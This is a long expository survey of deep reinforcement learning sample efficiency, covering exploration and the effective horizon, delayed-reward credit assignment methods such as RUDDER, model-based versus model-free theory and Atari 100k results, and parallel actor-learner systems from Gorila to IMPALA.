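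Korkmaz (2026) points out in *Counteractive RL* that most deep reinforcement learning agents still explore by occasionally taking a random action. Korkmaz replaces it with the action the network rates lowest. Early in training the ratings mean little, so the lowest-rated action earns about as much as a random one, but it tends to produce a larger gap between the estimate and its target, and so a larger update. On Atari 100k, this improved performance by 248% over the baseline method, with no extra computation. The benchmark leaves out games like Montezuma's Revenge, so the result shows only that agents can explore more efficiently where rewards are already easy to reach.

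### When random exploration is enough

Random exploration usually needs far fewer steps than the worst case. For the first 50 decisions of Freeway, with three actions available, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN both found the best policy in under 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference using a simple algorithm called GORP. At each point in the game, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it plays on at random to the end, and it repeats this m times to get an average return. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next decision. In a game with T decisions this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, which can also be written as

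T²Aᴴ, with H = k + log m / log A

For the best choice of k and m, H is the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many decisions ahead the agent has to search exhaustively before it can estimate the rest from random play. If H is much smaller than T, the agent needs far less experience than in the worst case.

The easiest games need only k = 1. In these, the action that gives the best average result when followed by random play is also the best action for a perfect player. In Breakout, for instance, even a random player will probably score more after returning the ball than after missing it.

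Laidlaw and colleagues checked this condition in 155 environments from Atari, Procgen's generated video-game levels and MiniGrid's small grid worlds. They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps so that a program could list every state and compute the exact values. They then trained PPO for five million steps in each environment.

| | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
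| Best action under random play is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

The condition held in about two-thirds of the environments. PPO solved 77% of those and 29% of the others. In 86% of cases, the effective horizon correctly predicted whether PPO or DQN would succeed. Its predictions of how many steps they would need were much rougher, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. For Freeway, the calculated H is at most 10.2, which allows up to 184 million steps, over a hundred times what the agents used. The worst-case formula, though, was typically off by a factor of more than 10 billion.

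In the 20-choice game with one rewarded path, the effective horizon is about as long as the game. Random play after the right first choice succeeds once in 524,288 attempts on average, and after the wrong one it never succeeds, so the agent usually needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to see any difference between the two choices. A long effective horizon is a better definition of a hard exploration problem than infrequent rewards. A game with constant rewards can still be hard if random play after a good action scores no better than random play after a bad one.

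The study is limited to deterministic environments, where an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the effective horizon to games with chance events. The original measure also does not account for generalisation between similar screens. Laidlaw and colleagues could not compute the effective horizon for full-length versions of seven Atari games, so they ran GORP on them instead. GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two games and at least one of them on three more.

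### Rewards that come late

Now suppose that each right choice in the 20-choice game earns a point, but the agent sees only the total at the end. Rewards are common, since random play scores about 10 points every game, but the agent has trouble working out which choices earned them.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, every action has the same return, so policy-gradient methods give them all the same factor (R − b) in the update. If the total is 13 and the baseline is 10, the update makes all 20 choices more likely, including the seven wrong ones. These errors cancel only over many episodes, because a wrong choice appears slightly more often in episodes with low returns.

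The correct first choice adds one point to the total, while the other 19 choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. After n random episodes, the difference between the average scores for left and right has a standard error of √(19/n). About 170 episodes reduce that error to a third of a point. The same episodes serve for all 20 choices, so by then the agent would probably get all of them correct.

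| Reward in the 20-choice game | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| A point straight after each right choice | 1 |
| The same points, shown only as a total at the end | About 170 |
| A reward for one complete path and nothing else | About a million |

The gap widens quickly in longer games. With 40 choices, the game with the delayed total would take about 350 episodes, and the one with a single rewarded path would take about a trillion. Delay alone is a much smaller problem than rarity, at least for methods that use complete returns. Laidlaw and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When they move frequent rewards to the end of the episode, the effective horizon stays short because GORP plays every episode to the end anyway.

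But 170 times as much experience is still a lot, and chance events add more noise than the agent's own choices do. Bootstrapping reduces the noise by replacing most of the return with an estimate, but the effect of a reward then has to spread back through those estimates. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates this takes can grow exponentially with the delay, though in the corridor example the number of episodes grew only in proportion to the corridor's length.

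### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

RUDDER tries to avoid both problems by paying the reward earlier. It trains an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the return of the whole episode from what has happened so far. If Ĝₜ is the prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

r̃ₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

Suppose the predicted total reward is 10 until the agent picks up a key, then jumps to 18 and stays there. Picking up the key earns an immediate reward of 8, and later steps earn nothing. The changes in prediction add up to the final prediction, and RUDDER adds any remaining prediction error to the reward at the end, so the episode's total reward stays the same. The best policy therefore stays the same too, even if the predictions are poor. With perfect predictions, no action affects the expected reward of later steps, so the agent can judge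 an action by its average immediate reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks with adjustable reward delays. In one of them, the agent can defuse a bomb for a large reward at the end of the episode or collect small rewards for running away. RUDDER learned all three tasks significantly faster than the methods it was compared with, and its advantage seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

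RUDDER's gains on Atari were much smaller. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained both versions for 200 million frames on 52 games, with three runs per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO alone on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER was ahead on 29 and PPO on 23. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time by chance. RUDDER scored considerably higher on four games chosen for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. Late rewards therefore seem to be a serious problem in some Atari games but not in most. RUDDER also has drawbacks. Its LSTM takes time to train, works poorly on very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

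*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods that find the new rewards in other ways. One fits a reward for every step so that the sum matches the episode's return. A variant reduces the computation by fitting only a random selection of steps.

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compares RUDDER with a method that looks for the decisive step directly. The task, adapted from an example in the RUDDER paper, is to decide whether a watch is worth repairing, and the result arrives 50 steps after the decision. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, uses a statistical test to pick out the parts the agent controls, and keeps an average return for each decision that changes them. Over 20 runs, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes to learn the task, against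 3,327 for RUDDER. This is good evidence that finding the decisive step saves experience, but counting changes works only when the state has a few clearly separate parts, and would be much harder with a screen of 7,056 pixels.

Selvakumar also tried a looser version on a language model that completes tasks by operating simulated apps. This version gives extra credit to actions that change something, such as sending a message, without testing whether they caused the result. The success rate rose from 35% to 46%, but with only one training run for each method, the difference could be luck.

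In language models, the reward can be delayed by thousands of tokens, and GRPO spreads the credit evenly over all of them. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, apply RUDDER's idea to this case. They divide the model's reasoning into segments and give more credit to those that more strongly raise the model's own probability of producing a known correct answer and solution. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps with each method.

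| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT is ahead on four of the five tests, but the margins are small. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so even the largest gap is fewer than two questions. The method also needs a worked solution to each problem, which gives it information GRPO lacks. Ielanskyi and colleagues report that it used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. With that much more computation, GRPO could have trained longer and might have closed the gap, though it would have needed more attempts at the problems.

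## Whether the missing model is to blame

A reward may carry less than one bit, but each step also shows the agent where its action led. Suppose an agent opens a door, looks into a room and leaves without finding anything. Much later it enters the same room from the other side and finds a treasure. An agent with a model of where the door leads can raise the door's value straight away. An agent that made one Q-learning update at the door and then discarded the transition has to open the door again before it can raise that value.

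The example makes precise a common explanation of why model-free methods need so much experience. Every transition (s, a, r, s′) carries information about how the environment works, but a model-free learner keeps only the transition's effect on its value estimate. If this loss of information is the main cause, learners with a model should need less experience than model-free learners that explore as well and train as much.

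### What counts as model-free

Theorists define "model-free" precisely in two ways, one of which is based on memory. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, where they call an algorithm model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model, however many samples it has collected. In a problem with S states and A actions, a full model needs a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, or S² × A numbers, while a table of Q values holds S × A. With 1,000 states and four actions, the full model needs 4 million numbers and the table 4,000.

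This definition works for algorithms that use tables, but not for those that learn from screens. A table of probabilities for every pair of Atari screens would not fit in any computer, so any neural network is far smaller than that table. Taken literally, the definition would classify even SimPLe as model-free, although SimPLe learns to predict the next frame.

The other definition restricts the information an algorithm can use. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun et al., 2018) calls an algorithm model-free if it has access to states only through the outputs of a given set of functions, such as candidate Q functions. These outputs can indicate how good the next state is, but the algorithm has no access to the state itself. DQN fits this definition fairly well, because the next screen enters its update only through maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

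### Small problems with a table

When every state has its own table entry, Q-learning turns out to be nearly as efficient as methods with a model, provided it explores well. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, measured *regret*, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with the best policy. If episodes last H steps and training lasts T steps, the guarantees are, ignoring constants and logarithms:

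- best possible, which model-based methods reach: √(H² S A T)
- their version of Q-learning: √(H³ S A T)

If an episode has H steps, the difference is a factor of √H in regret, or about H times as much experience for the same accuracy. For 100-step episodes, that means up to 10 times the regret and 100 times the experience. The guarantee for Q-learning is an upper limit on its regret, so the true gap may be smaller.

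Jin and colleagues' version starts every Q value at H, the highest possible return, and adds a bonus to each update. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Actions therefore look attractive until the agent has tried them often. The step size is (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives most of the weight to the latest visits, because early updates relied on poor estimates of the next state.

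With epsilon-greedy exploration and values that start at zero, Q-learning can need exponentially many episodes. The proof uses a "combination lock", where the agent must make H/2 correct choices in a row before it gets any reward. With two actions and H = 40, this closely resembles the 20-choice game with a million paths. A model alone would not help there, because an agent that has never seen a reward has nothing to plan for.

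Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, took exploration out of the problem. They assumed a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action at each update, and asked how many samples it takes to get every Q value within ε of the truth. Ignoring logarithms, the answers are:

- Q-learning: S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)
- the best methods: S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

The ratio is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at DQN's discount factor of 0.99. Li, Cai and colleagues also showed that this gap is real by constructing a problem with four states and two actions where the number of samples Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). With only one action, the fourth power drops to the third. They attribute the gap to overestimation, because the target then has no maximum to take over different actions.

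Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, closed the gap without adding a model. His algorithm works in rounds. At the start of each round it freezes a copy of the table, Q̄, and averages many samples to estimate the copy's targets accurately. Each update in the round then aims at

(noisy target from Q) − (noisy target from Q̄) + (accurate target from Q̄)

Both noisy targets come from the same sample, so most of the noise cancels when Q and Q̄ are close. The algorithm stores only a few tables of S × A numbers and reaches the third power, up to a logarithm. So in this setting, the factor of 100 comes from noise in the updates, not from the lack of a model.

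Model-based methods keep one advantage in this theory. Chen, Chi and colleagues note that these methods are optimal even when samples are extremely scarce, while standard Q-learning is not always optimal. It is still unknown whether any model-free method can match them at every sample size while still using less memory.

### Problems with more structure

The strongest theoretical support for the claim comes from problems where the environment follows a simple rule. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem, the state is a list of d numbers, such as positions and speeds. Each next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) compared two ways of estimating the value of a fixed policy. A temporal-difference method needed d times as many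 samples as a method that first estimated the linear rule.

Counting equations gives a rough reason. For a fixed policy, the linear rule has d² unknowns, and each transition supplies d equations, one for each number in the next state. The value function has about d²/2 unknowns, but each transition supplies only one equation. So the model needs on the order of d transitions and the value function on the order of d². The difference is large when the state has 20 numbers, and it arises for exactly the reason claimed, since the model-free method turns 20 observed numbers into one.

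Sun and colleagues proved a gap between model-free and model-based methods that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The states in their problems consist of several variables, each depending on only a few others. But Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023) point out in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods* that the efficient algorithm in that proof must be given the set of problems it might face.

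Pinon and colleagues therefore designed problems that a more general method can solve. Each episode starts on one of two branches, chosen at random. On the left branch, the agent's actions have no effect, and a third of the episodes end in a rewarding state. On the right branch, the agent's actions fully determine the final state, but only one of exponentially many final states has a reward, and it is the same one the agent has often seen on the left.

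The goal-seeking method acts at random and records which final state gave the reward. It also learns to predict, from the current state and the final state, which action the agent took. It then chooses the actions that the predictor associates with the rewarding state. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon, whereas a broad class of other methods needs exponentially many interactions. In a test with neural networks, the goal-seeking method trained on 1,000 episodes, while PPO and a method related to DQN trained on 50,000. The two model-free methods soon failed as the horizon grew, but the goal-seeking method kept working at much longer horizons.

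This counts against the claim that the missing model is to blame. The exponential bound also applies to tree search with access to the true environment, and the method that succeeds never predicts a next state. It succeeds because it remembers which state was rewarding and uses that state as a goal.

None of these theorems settles the question for deep networks. The results for small problems describe the worst case and assume that nothing learned about one state carries over to another. Tu and Recht's result assumes the environment is linear. The bound in Pinon and colleagues' paper applies to learners that treat all the numbers in the state alike, but a convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. The Q-learning that Jin and colleagues analyse uses each sample only once, while DQN keeps a million transitions for reuse.

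### SimPLe and a retuned Rainbow

The first results on Atari 100k seemed to show that a model saves experience. SimPLe alternates between playing the real game and training a PPO policy inside its model of the game. Kaiser and colleagues found that it was at least twice as sample-efficient on more than half of the 26 games as the model-free agents they compared it with. On Freeway the advantage was more than tenfold.

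But SimPLe's policy also trained far more per real step than standard Rainbow, which makes one update every four steps. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) tested a version of Rainbow called DER, which makes one update per step. It roughly matched SimPLe while replaying 3.2 million transitions, about a fifth of the 15.2 million steps that SimPLe simulated.

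Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, went further and gave Rainbow eight updates per step. These are the scores after 100,000 steps:

| Agent | Median, 26 games | Mean, 26 games |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow as Kaiser and colleagues tuned it | 2.3% | 11% |
| SimPLe | 10.2% | 37% |
| Rainbow with eight updates per step | 20.4% | 29% |

SimPLe and Kielak's Rainbow each outscored the other on 13 games. Rainbow scored higher on Freeway, 25 points to 16.7, although that game had best shown SimPLe's advantage. SimPLe's higher mean came from a few games where it was far ahead, such as Crazy Climber, where it scored 62,584 to Rainbow's 21,328. Rainbow trained in less than 24 hours on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks.

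Kielak concluded that most of the recent gains, including SimPLe's, came from extra updates rather than from the new methods. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling had earlier found something similar. They trained DQN on 100 simulated steps for every real one, using a model learned during training, and it did no better than DQN given extra updates on real data. These studies show that an agent didn't need a model to reach SimPLe's level. They don't show what a better model could do, and SimPLe's 13 wins suggest that even an early model helped on some games.

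### How a replay buffer resembles a model

Extra updates can replace a model because a replay buffer holds much of the same information. Suppose the buffer contains ten transitions in which the agent took action a in state s and received reward r. Seven led to state x and three to state y. If the agent replays them many times with a small learning rate, Q(s, a) settles close to

r + γ [ 0.7 maxₐ′ Q(x, a′) + 0.3 maxₐ′ Q(y, a′) ]

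A model built by counting would assign x and y probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and planning with it would give the same value. So with a table and a fixed buffer, replaying until the values settle gives the same values as building a model and planning with it, as long as both methods treat untried actions the same way. In the door example, an agent that still has the old transition in its buffer can raise the door's value the next time it draws that transition.

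The same idea appears in the theory of small problems, where Wainwright describes the standard model-based method as using all the data at once, while ordinary Q-learning uses one sample at a time. Much of the difference between "model-based" and "model-free" methods in those theorems therefore comes from whether the method keeps its data or discards it.

However, a replay buffer contains only transitions the agent has experienced. It has no record of what would have followed if the agent had moved left instead of right, or of what comes after a screen the agent has just reached for the first time. A learned model can predict both, but its predictions may be wrong. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expected replay to do at least as well as a learned model that only supplies extra transitions from states the agent has already visited. They expected models to be more useful for other purposes,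 such as planning ahead before choosing an action.

Kielak argues that simulated transitions can provide no more real information than the data the model learned from. That is true, but a model may extract more from the same data. If it has learned how a ball bounces off one part of a wall, it may correctly predict a bounce off another part. A Q network can generalise too, and only experiments can show which generalises better.

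### Agents with better models

Learned models have improved much since SimPLe. EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero, passed the human median on Atari 100k in 2021, two years before the model-free BBF came close. Before each move, EfficientZero simulates several possible continuations in its learned model and uses the results to choose the move. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), held the record when Burchi and Timofte (2025) surveyed the field in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*.

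The Dreamer agents use their model for practice instead. DreamerV3 compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game continues. Its policy then trains on imagined sequences of codes, which take much less computation to produce than images. Burchi and Timofte's own agent, EMERALD, works similarly. Each training batch starts 1,024 imagined sequences of 15 steps, or 15,360 steps of practice.

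*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EASimulus, the most recent practice agent in the table below. The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Agent | Year | Use of a learned model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Practice | 33% | 13% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Practice | 112% | 49% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Practice | 146% | 37% |
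| EMERALD | 2025 | Practice | 134% | 51% |
| EASimulus | 2026 | Practice | 182% | 77% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Looking ahead | 243% | 129% |
| BBF | 2023 | None | 225% | 92% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues' agent | 2026 | None | 180% | 105% |

Agents that only practise inside a model still have lower medians than the two best model-free agents, while EfficientZero V2, which looks ahead, leads on both measures. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected this pattern, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. BBF's resets and changing discount factor have nothing to do with models, and a Dreamer agent might benefit from them too. EfficientZero V2 also differs from BBF in much more than its search.

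It seems clear that the lack of a model no longer keeps an agent below the human median on these 26 games, because a model-free agent reached it with two hours of experience.

Learning a model may also improve the network's training, however the agent uses the predictions. EASimulus extends an earlier agent, Simulus, by also training it to predict which parts of the image will change noticeably. The policy never uses these predictions directly, but when Peng and colleagues removed the prediction task, the mean score over six games fell by about 40 percentage points. BBF benefits in much the same way from predicting its own future representations, which suggests that a model-free agent can get this benefit without planning or imagined practice.

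Model-based agents have a clearer lead in robot control from images. Peng and colleagues compared agents on ten hard tasks from the Control Suite, with 500,000 decisions on each. The model-free DrQ-v2 had a mean return of 486 out of 1,000, DreamerV3 had 606, and their own extension of DreamerV3 had 724. DrQ-v2 had the best score on one task, making a four-legged robot walk. It is also several years older than the newest agent in the comparison.

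The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the kind of model. Burchi and Timofte timed three agents on Breakout with the Atari 100k allowance and one RTX 3090 graphics card. EMERALD took 17 hours, and Δ-IRIS, which trains its policy on reconstructed images, took 27. DIAMOND took 75 hours because it generates each imagined frame with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. BBF needs about ten hours on half of a different GPU. *Bigger, Better, Faster* reports that BBF performed about as well as the original EfficientZero in a quarter of the time or less. On this benchmark, agents with a model have usually needed more computation to reach a similar score.

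### When imagined experience misleads

A policy trained inside a model can learn from the model's mistakes. Crafter is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting coal or making an iron pickaxe. Burchi and Timofte found that DreamerV3's reconstructed images of Crafter left out diamonds and the arrows that skeletons shoot. An agent can hardly learn to dodge arrows if they are missing from the imagined games it trains on.

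EMERALD keeps a four-by-four grid of codes for each image, so it loses less detail. Its score on Crafter is roughly a geometric mean of the success rates on the 22 achievements. After 10 million steps it scored 58.1%, compared with 50.5% for human experts and 31.8% for a version with a single compressed code. Both versions had a model and the same amount of experience, so the quality of the model made a larger difference here than the choice between DreamerV3 and many of its rivals.

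Even a model that sees everything relevant can make learning worse. MBPO is a robot-control method that uses a learned model to generate short sequences from real states, then trains SAC on them. It learned much faster than plain SAC on the OpenAI Gym tasks, a popular set of simulated robots. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Fixing That Free Lunch*, studied seven Control Suite tasks where MBPO did worse than SAC, although both sets of tasks involve similar robots. They traced the failures to two design choices. The model learned rewards and movements on mismatched scales, which made the value estimates too low, and the form of its prediction targets made the generated steps more error-prone. With both corrected, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks. Model-generated experience can therefore reduce the need for real experience, but a method tuned on one set of tasks may lose that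 advantage on another.

The lack of a model better explains why A3C and PPO need so much experience than why DQN does. These on-policy methods discard each transition after one or a few updates, so they have neither a model nor a replay buffer that could take its place. Their agents can learn more about a door only by going through it again, which is much easier when hundreds of copies of the game are running at once.

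## Running many actors in parallel: from Gorila to IMPALA

Running many copies of a game at once generates experience faster. It also makes the data in each update more varied, which was one purpose of DQN's replay buffer.

Suppose an update averages the gradients from n steps, and the gradients from any two of those steps have a correlation of r. The average is then about as precise as an average over

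n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent steps. For 32 consecutive steps of one Breakout game, r might be 0.9, which makes the batch worth about 1.1 independent steps. For 32 steps from 32 separate games, r is close to 0 and the batch is worth nearly 32. This only works if the copies have reached different points in the game, so some designs also make the actors explore in different ways.

With varied batches, an on-policy method such as actor-critic can train a deep network without a replay buffer, though it still discards each step soon after using it.

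The main designs of 2015 to 2018 differ in what travels between the parts of the system and in who has to wait.

| Design | Year | What travels | Who computes the gradients | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorila | 2015 | Gradients and weights | 100 learners, one beside each actor | Nobody |
| A3C | 2016 | Gradients and weights | Each actor | Nobody |
| Batched A2C | 2017 | Screens, rewards and actions | One GPU | Every actor, for the slowest game |
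| GA3C | 2016 | Screens, actions and short pieces of experience | One GPU | Each actor, for its own next action |
| IMPALA | 2018 | Longer pieces of experience, and weights | One or more GPUs | The learner, if it runs out of data |

### Gorila

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan et al., 2015) introduced Gorila, a system that runs DQN across a cluster of machines. Gorila splits the main copy of the network's weights across 31 machines, which together form the *parameter server*. Each of 100 separate processes contains an actor, a replay buffer and a learner.

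Before every step, the actor copies the latest weights from the server. It then takes the step and stores the experience in its own buffer. A learner in the same process draws a batch from that buffer, computes the usual DQN gradient and sends only the gradient to the server, which applies it to the weights.

Because the learners don't wait for one another, a gradient may reach the server after other learners have changed the weights. The server discards gradients that are too old. Learners also discard gradients from data with unusually large errors.

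Within six hours of training, Gorila beat single-GPU DQN's scores on 19 of 49 games, and within 36 hours it beat them on 38, although DQN had trained for 12 to 14 days. By the end of its own training, Gorila was ahead on 41 games when play started from positions a professional player had reached, but on only 31 when play started at the beginning of the game. Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila played better from unfamiliar positions because its 100 actors had seen many more states.

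Gorila saved time by using more experience and more computation. It ran for 36 hours on about 130 machines, or about 195 machine-days, while DQN took at most 14 days on one GPU, though the machines differ.

### A3C

Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did without the cluster and the replay buffer. Their best-known method, asynchronous advantage actor-critic or A3C, runs 16 threads on one 16-core processor. Each thread has its own game and its own copy of the network, and repeats this cycle:

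1. Copy the shared weights.
2. Play five steps, or fewer if the episode ends.
3. Compute a return for each step from the rewards that followed, adding the network's value estimate for the last state if the game is still going.
4. Compute the gradient for the policy and the value function, and apply it to the shared weights.

The threads don't lock the shared weights while writing to them, so one thread can occasionally overwrite part of another's change. Each gradient is on-policy for the copy that played the five steps, but other threads have usually changed the shared weights by the time it arrives.

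Mnih and colleagues tried the same arrangement with other algorithms. With 16 threads instead of one, A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times faster, averaged over seven Atari games, and one-step Q-learning reached it 24.1 times faster. Sixteen threads can play at most about 16 times as many frames per hour, so the parallel version of Q-learning must have needed roughly a third less experience. This is good evidence that parallel actors can improve the data as well as supply more of it, though A3C showed no such improvement.

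After four days, A3C had a mean score of 497% over 57 games, compared with 464% for Prioritised DQN after eight days on a GPU. Its median was lower, at 117% against 128%. A3C reached roughly the same level in half the time, without a GPU. This comparison measures training time, so it shows little about how many frames each method needed. Mnih and colleagues thought that adding a replay buffer could substantially improve A3C's data efficiency.

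### Waiting for the slowest game

A GPU performs thousands of similar calculations at once, so it is efficient only with large batches. Sixteen threads that each process a few screens at a time leave it mostly idle.

The simplest remedy is to wait for every actor to finish its segment of play and then make one update from all their data. OpenAI released a version of this in 2017 called A2C, dropping the "asynchronous" from A3C. Some researchers had wondered whether the noise from asynchronous updates helped A3C to explore. OpenAI saw no evidence of that, and A2C did better than OpenAI's own asynchronous versions.

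*Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Castejón and Chandra, 2017) describes a batched version in which a single network on a GPU picks actions for 32 games in one pass, and eight worker processes carry them out. After five rounds, the program updates the network on all 160 steps. Training on 460 million frames of one game took 12 hours with the smaller of two networks.

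Clemente and colleagues also varied the number of parallel games from 16 to 256, raising the learning rate in proportion. Most settings gave similar scores after the same number of steps, and the larger ones completed those steps much sooner. With 256 games, training diverged in three of four cases. Up to a limit, then, running more games in parallel saved time without using more experience.

Batched A2C is slow when some steps take much longer than others, because every game must wait for the slowest one. If step times are exponentially distributed with an average of one unit, the slowest of 32 games takes about 4.1 units on average, and the other games are idle for most of that time. If the games wait for one another only after every 20 steps, the slow and fast steps partly even out, and the slowest game takes about 1.5 times the average time for those 20 steps.

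The difference can be just as large in practice. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) timed batched A2C on a task with slow restarts in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person, three-dimensional worlds. On 48 CPUs, A2C processed 5,000 frames a second when it waited after every step, and 17,500 when it waited only after each longer stretch of play.

Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL*, reduced the waiting further by using two stores of data. The actors fill one while the learner trains on the other, and the stores swap roles once the actors and the learner have both finished. This made A2C and PPO two to six times faster, and the learner always trains on data that is exactly one update old.

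### GA3C and its queues

*Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues, 2016) presents GA3C, which uses a GPU without making the actors wait for one another. GA3C keeps the only copy of the network on the GPU. An actor that needs an action puts its screen in a prediction queue, and a separate thread sends all the queued screens through the network together. The actors put finished experience in a second queue, and other threads take it from there for training.

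With a small network, GA3C made about four times as many decisions per second as a CPU version of A3C on the same machine. With the largest network, it made about 45 times as many, 490 per second compared with 11. An actor still waited 108 milliseconds on average for its action. Much of that wait was overhead, since the network's calculation took only a tenth of the time.

The network can change while experience waits in the training queue. By the time the experience is used, the network may assign the recorded action a very low probability, which can make the gradient very large. Babaeizadeh and colleagues added a small constant to the probabilities to prevent this. They also found that training was more stable when each update used at least 20 to 40 steps.

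This lag grows as the learner gets busier. Suppose each of n actors produces a fraction ρ of the data the learner can process. Under standard assumptions about random arrivals, Liu and colleagues show that the average lag is nρ / (1 − nρ) updates. In their example, an actor produces 100 frames a second and the learner can process 4,000, so ρ is 0.025. The average lag is then 1 update with 20 actors, 9 updates with 36 actors and 39 updates with 39 actors. A designer who wants to keep an expensive GPU fully occupied has to accept old data or limit the queue.

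### One cycle of IMPALA

IMPALA, the importance weighted actor-learner architecture, also separates acting from learning, but each actor has its own copy of the policy and needn't ask the GPU for every action. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The actor copies the latest weights from the learner.
2. It plays a fixed number of steps, for example 100, without changing those weights.
3. It puts the whole *trajectory* in a queue. This contains the states, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities its policy gave to the actions.
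4. The actor immediately fetches new weights and starts again.
5. The learner takes a batch of trajectories from many actors and makes one update to the policy and the value function.

The recorded probabilities are necessary because the learner has usually made several updates since the actor copied its weights. A correction called V-trace uses these probabilities to adjust for the difference between the actor's policy and the learner's.

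Sending trajectories also tends to require less communication than sending gradients. A gradient has one number for every weight, however few steps it came from. For the smaller of IMPALA's two networks, with 1.2 million weights, that is 4.8 megabytes at four bytes each. A hundred Atari screens of 84 by 84 grey pixels take about 0.7 megabytes. (The actor still has to download the weights before each trajectory.)

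The main advantage is that the GPU can process many steps at once. With 32 trajectories of 100 steps each, the learner has all 3,200 screens, so the convolutional layers can process them together. Only the recurrent part of the network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, has to process each trajectory's steps in order. The output layer can then process all 3,200 steps together. An A3C thread never has more than a few steps to work on, because it must update before it continues playing.

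With large networks, one GPU may not keep up with the actors. IMPALA can then use several learners, each storing part of the weights. Each actor collects weights from all the learners but sends its experience to only one. The learners compute gradients on different batches and update the weights together, so none of them continues with an older version. With the deeper network, eight learners processed 210,000 frames a second, seven times as many as one learner, and reached almost the same final score after the same number of frames.

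### How fast it was

Espeholt and colleagues measured all the systems on two DeepMind Lab tasks with the smaller network. The GPUs were Nvidia P100s.

| System | CPUs | GPUs | Frames per second, first task | Frames per second, task with slow restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, one machine | 64 | 0 | 6,500 | 9,000 |
| Batched A2C, waiting after each step | 48 | 1 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Batched A2C, waiting after each trajectory | 48 | 0 | 16,000 | 17,500 |
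| IMPALA, one machine | 48 | 1 | 21,000 | 24,000 |
| A3C, distributed | 200 | 0 | 46,000 | 50,000 |
| IMPALA, distributed | 375 | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| IMPALA, distributed, larger batches | 500 | 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The fastest version of IMPALA was about five times as fast as distributed A3C, but it used 2.5 times as many CPUs. It processed 500 frames a second per CPU, compared with 230 to 250 for A3C. So about half of the improvement (on a multiplicative scale) came from a better design and a GPU, and the rest came from the additional CPUs. On a single machine, IMPALA was only modestly faster than the better version of batched A2C.

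With a small network, IMPALA finished the usual Atari training run of 200 million frames on a single game, or 39 days of play, in less than an hour.

### One agent for many tasks

Espeholt and colleagues used IMPALA's speed to train single agents on many tasks at once, by giving different tasks to different actors. They introduced a benchmark, DMLab-30, with 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, including mazes, laser tag and following written instructions. An agent's overall score is the average of its human-normalised scores on the tasks, each capped at 100%.

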